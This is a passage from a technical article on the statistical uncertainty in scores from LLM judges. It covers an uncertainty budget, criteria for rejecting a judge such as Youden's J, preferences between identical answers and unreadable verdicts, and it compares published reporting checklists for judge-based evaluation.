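| Source | Contribution | Does more data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test answers | 0.006 | Yes, more judge verdicts |
| Choice of calibration answers | 0.019 | Yes, more human labels |
| Variation between repeat runs | In the rows above | Yes, more answers or more repeats |
| Prompt wording | 0, same prompt throughout | No |
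| Transfer to new questions | 0.017, from limits of ±0.03 | Only labels on the new questions |
| Judge version | 0, same version throughout | No, a new version needs new verdicts on the labelled answers |
| Shared errors in the human labels | Unknown | No, unless better-qualified people do the labelling |
| Total (in quadrature) | 0.027, without the unknown row | |

Judging another 100,000 answers would reduce only the smallest of the three numerical entries. The human labels and the transfer allowance contribute about equally, so the company should spend its money on labels for the new questions, because those would reduce both.

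Repeat variation has no separate uncertainty figure because random changes in the judge's verdicts already contribute to the scatter between answers. Counting it again would make the interval too wide. But if a shift affects a whole run, the user can detect it only by repeating the run.

The uncertainty entries for the prompt and the judge's version are zero only while both stay fixed. A user who rewords the prompt and cannot recalibrate can score the same answers with several wordings and use the spread of the scores across wordings as the prompt's uncertainty. Scoring more answers won't reduce this spread.

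Some entries may also depend on each other. A new version of the judge might react differently to a reworded prompt, so the two changes could reinforce each other. If the user cannot tell how strongly two sources are linked, EA suggests a worst-case estimate that adds their contributions directly. Two entries of 0.02 then contribute 0.04 instead of 0.028.

If the people who labelled the answers all missed the same kind of mistake, the judge's corrected score will contain their error. A second, better-qualified group can estimate the size of that error by labelling some of the same answers.

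### When to reject a judge

With labels from the same source, PPI++ gives a judge with a J near zero almost no weight, so the judge neither harms nor improves the estimate much. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, J would be 0.1, and 1,000 verdicts would improve an estimate from 200 human labels about as much as one or two more human labels would. The judge with a J of 0.6 improved the estimate as much as 91 more human labels would. Fiedler warns that switching to another estimator is often the wrong response to a low J, and that people should treat all the estimates with more caution.

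Other grounds for rejection don't show up in J. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, test whether a judge returns readable verdicts, whether it invents a preference between two identical answers, and whether it picks the better of two different answers. ("Dark current" is their name for a preference between identical answers, after the signal a light sensor gives in the dark.) Their limits are as follows:

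- At most 1% of the verdicts are unreadable.
- The upper 95% limit for preferences between identical answers is below 5%.
- The lower 95% limit for correct choices is at least 75%.

They chose these thresholds as working rules, and other uses may need different ones.

Passing one test is weak evidence that a judge will pass the others. A judge that always declared a tie would be right on every pair of identical answers but could never pick the better of two different ones. With a strict prompt, Qwen2.5 32B showed no preference in 102 pairs of identical answers, but it picked the better of two different answers only 59% of the time.

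With a neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b showed the reverse pattern. It chose correctly 89% of the time but preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 pairs. That is only 2%, but the upper limit for the true rate is 6%, so the judge missed the 5% threshold. Usami and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the true rate is above 5%. In such a case, it makes more sense to test more pairs than to reject the judge.

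Devstral Small 2 failed because it wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting that the program did not accept. The researchers withheld all its results, although someone free to change the program could probably fix the problem.

Whether a judge is good enough can also depend on how much harm its mistakes do. In 204 verdicts on different answers, Qwen2.5 made 35 wrong choices and declared 1 tie with the neutral prompt. With the strict prompt, it made 16 wrong choices, declared 67 ties and gave 1 unreadable verdict. If the unreadable verdict counts as a wrong choice, the strict prompt is better as long as a tie does less than about 27% as much harm as a wrong choice. That may be true if a person reviews the ties, but a system that must always pick a winner would do better with the neutral prompt.

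A judge that does well on average can also do so badly on one task that the user should reject it for that task. On 485 new pairs, a version of Qwen3.5 passed all the overall tests with both prompts. But with the strict prompt, only 38% of its verdicts on precise instruction following were correct.

### What the published reporting rules cover

Fiedler proposes a seven-item checklist, the closest of the published rules to the calculations above. Authors should:

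1. name the quantity they estimate, and say whether they corrected it and how;
2. keep the score of one model separate from comparisons between models;
3. state the size of the calibration set and whether several models share it;
4. give confidence intervals and say which sources of randomness they include;
5. report sensitivity, specificity and J;
6. add ΔJ with its interval when they compare models;
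7. weaken their claims if these figures look bad.

An author who followed this list and presented 0.72 ± 0.028 as the model's accuracy would have to say that the score is uncorrected and that the interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test answers. But the list does not include a transfer allowance. Fiedler acknowledges that later answers may differ from the calibration answers, and that J and ΔJ would not reveal the resulting bias.

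Norman and colleagues propose a five-step Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. Before deploying a judge, the user should report chance-corrected agreement, measure position bias with the answers in both orders, repeat the evaluation at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks of different kinds. The last step is to confirm that a judge with repeat agreement above 0.95 also has a position bias below 0.10. These steps would expose a consistent but biased judge, but a user can complete them all on public benchmarks without any human labels on the kind of answer the judge will score.

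The first step also needs care. Norman and colleagues write that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a chance-corrected value (Cohen's kappa) of about 0.48, and they put chance agreement at about one third. These figures are inconsistent, because 85% agreement with one-third chance agreement implies a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Their agreement figure probably leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa includes them. Authors should calculate both figures on the same pairs.

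Usami and colleagues adapt datasheets and model cards, which developers publish to describe datasets and models, to describe judges. They want every reported property of a judge to come with a test that the judge could fail and a stated consequence of failing. They define a judge as its full configuration, including the prompt template, the software that reads the verdicts and the system that runs the model, so changing any of these creates a new judge. Their rules give strong guidance on whether to adopt a judge, but they don't cover correcting its scores.

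*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest list, with 45 questions. The list includes the judge's version and date of access, plans for maintaining or retiring the system, the harm that wrong results could cause, and whether the concept should be evaluated at all. None of the questions mentions confidence intervals.

A reviewer should also ask for four things that none of these rules requires.

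- The result from the human labels alone, next to the corrected score. In the example with 200 labels, this would show that the judge narrowed the interval only from ±0.064 to ±0.053.
- An uncertainty budget with a reason for every zero, and with the sources that more data cannot reduce clearly marked.
- A test of the correction on a held-out model or task, with the transfer error and its interval. If nobody has run one, the authors should state what allowance they made instead.
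- The rate at which two people, working independently, gave the same label to the same calibration answers.
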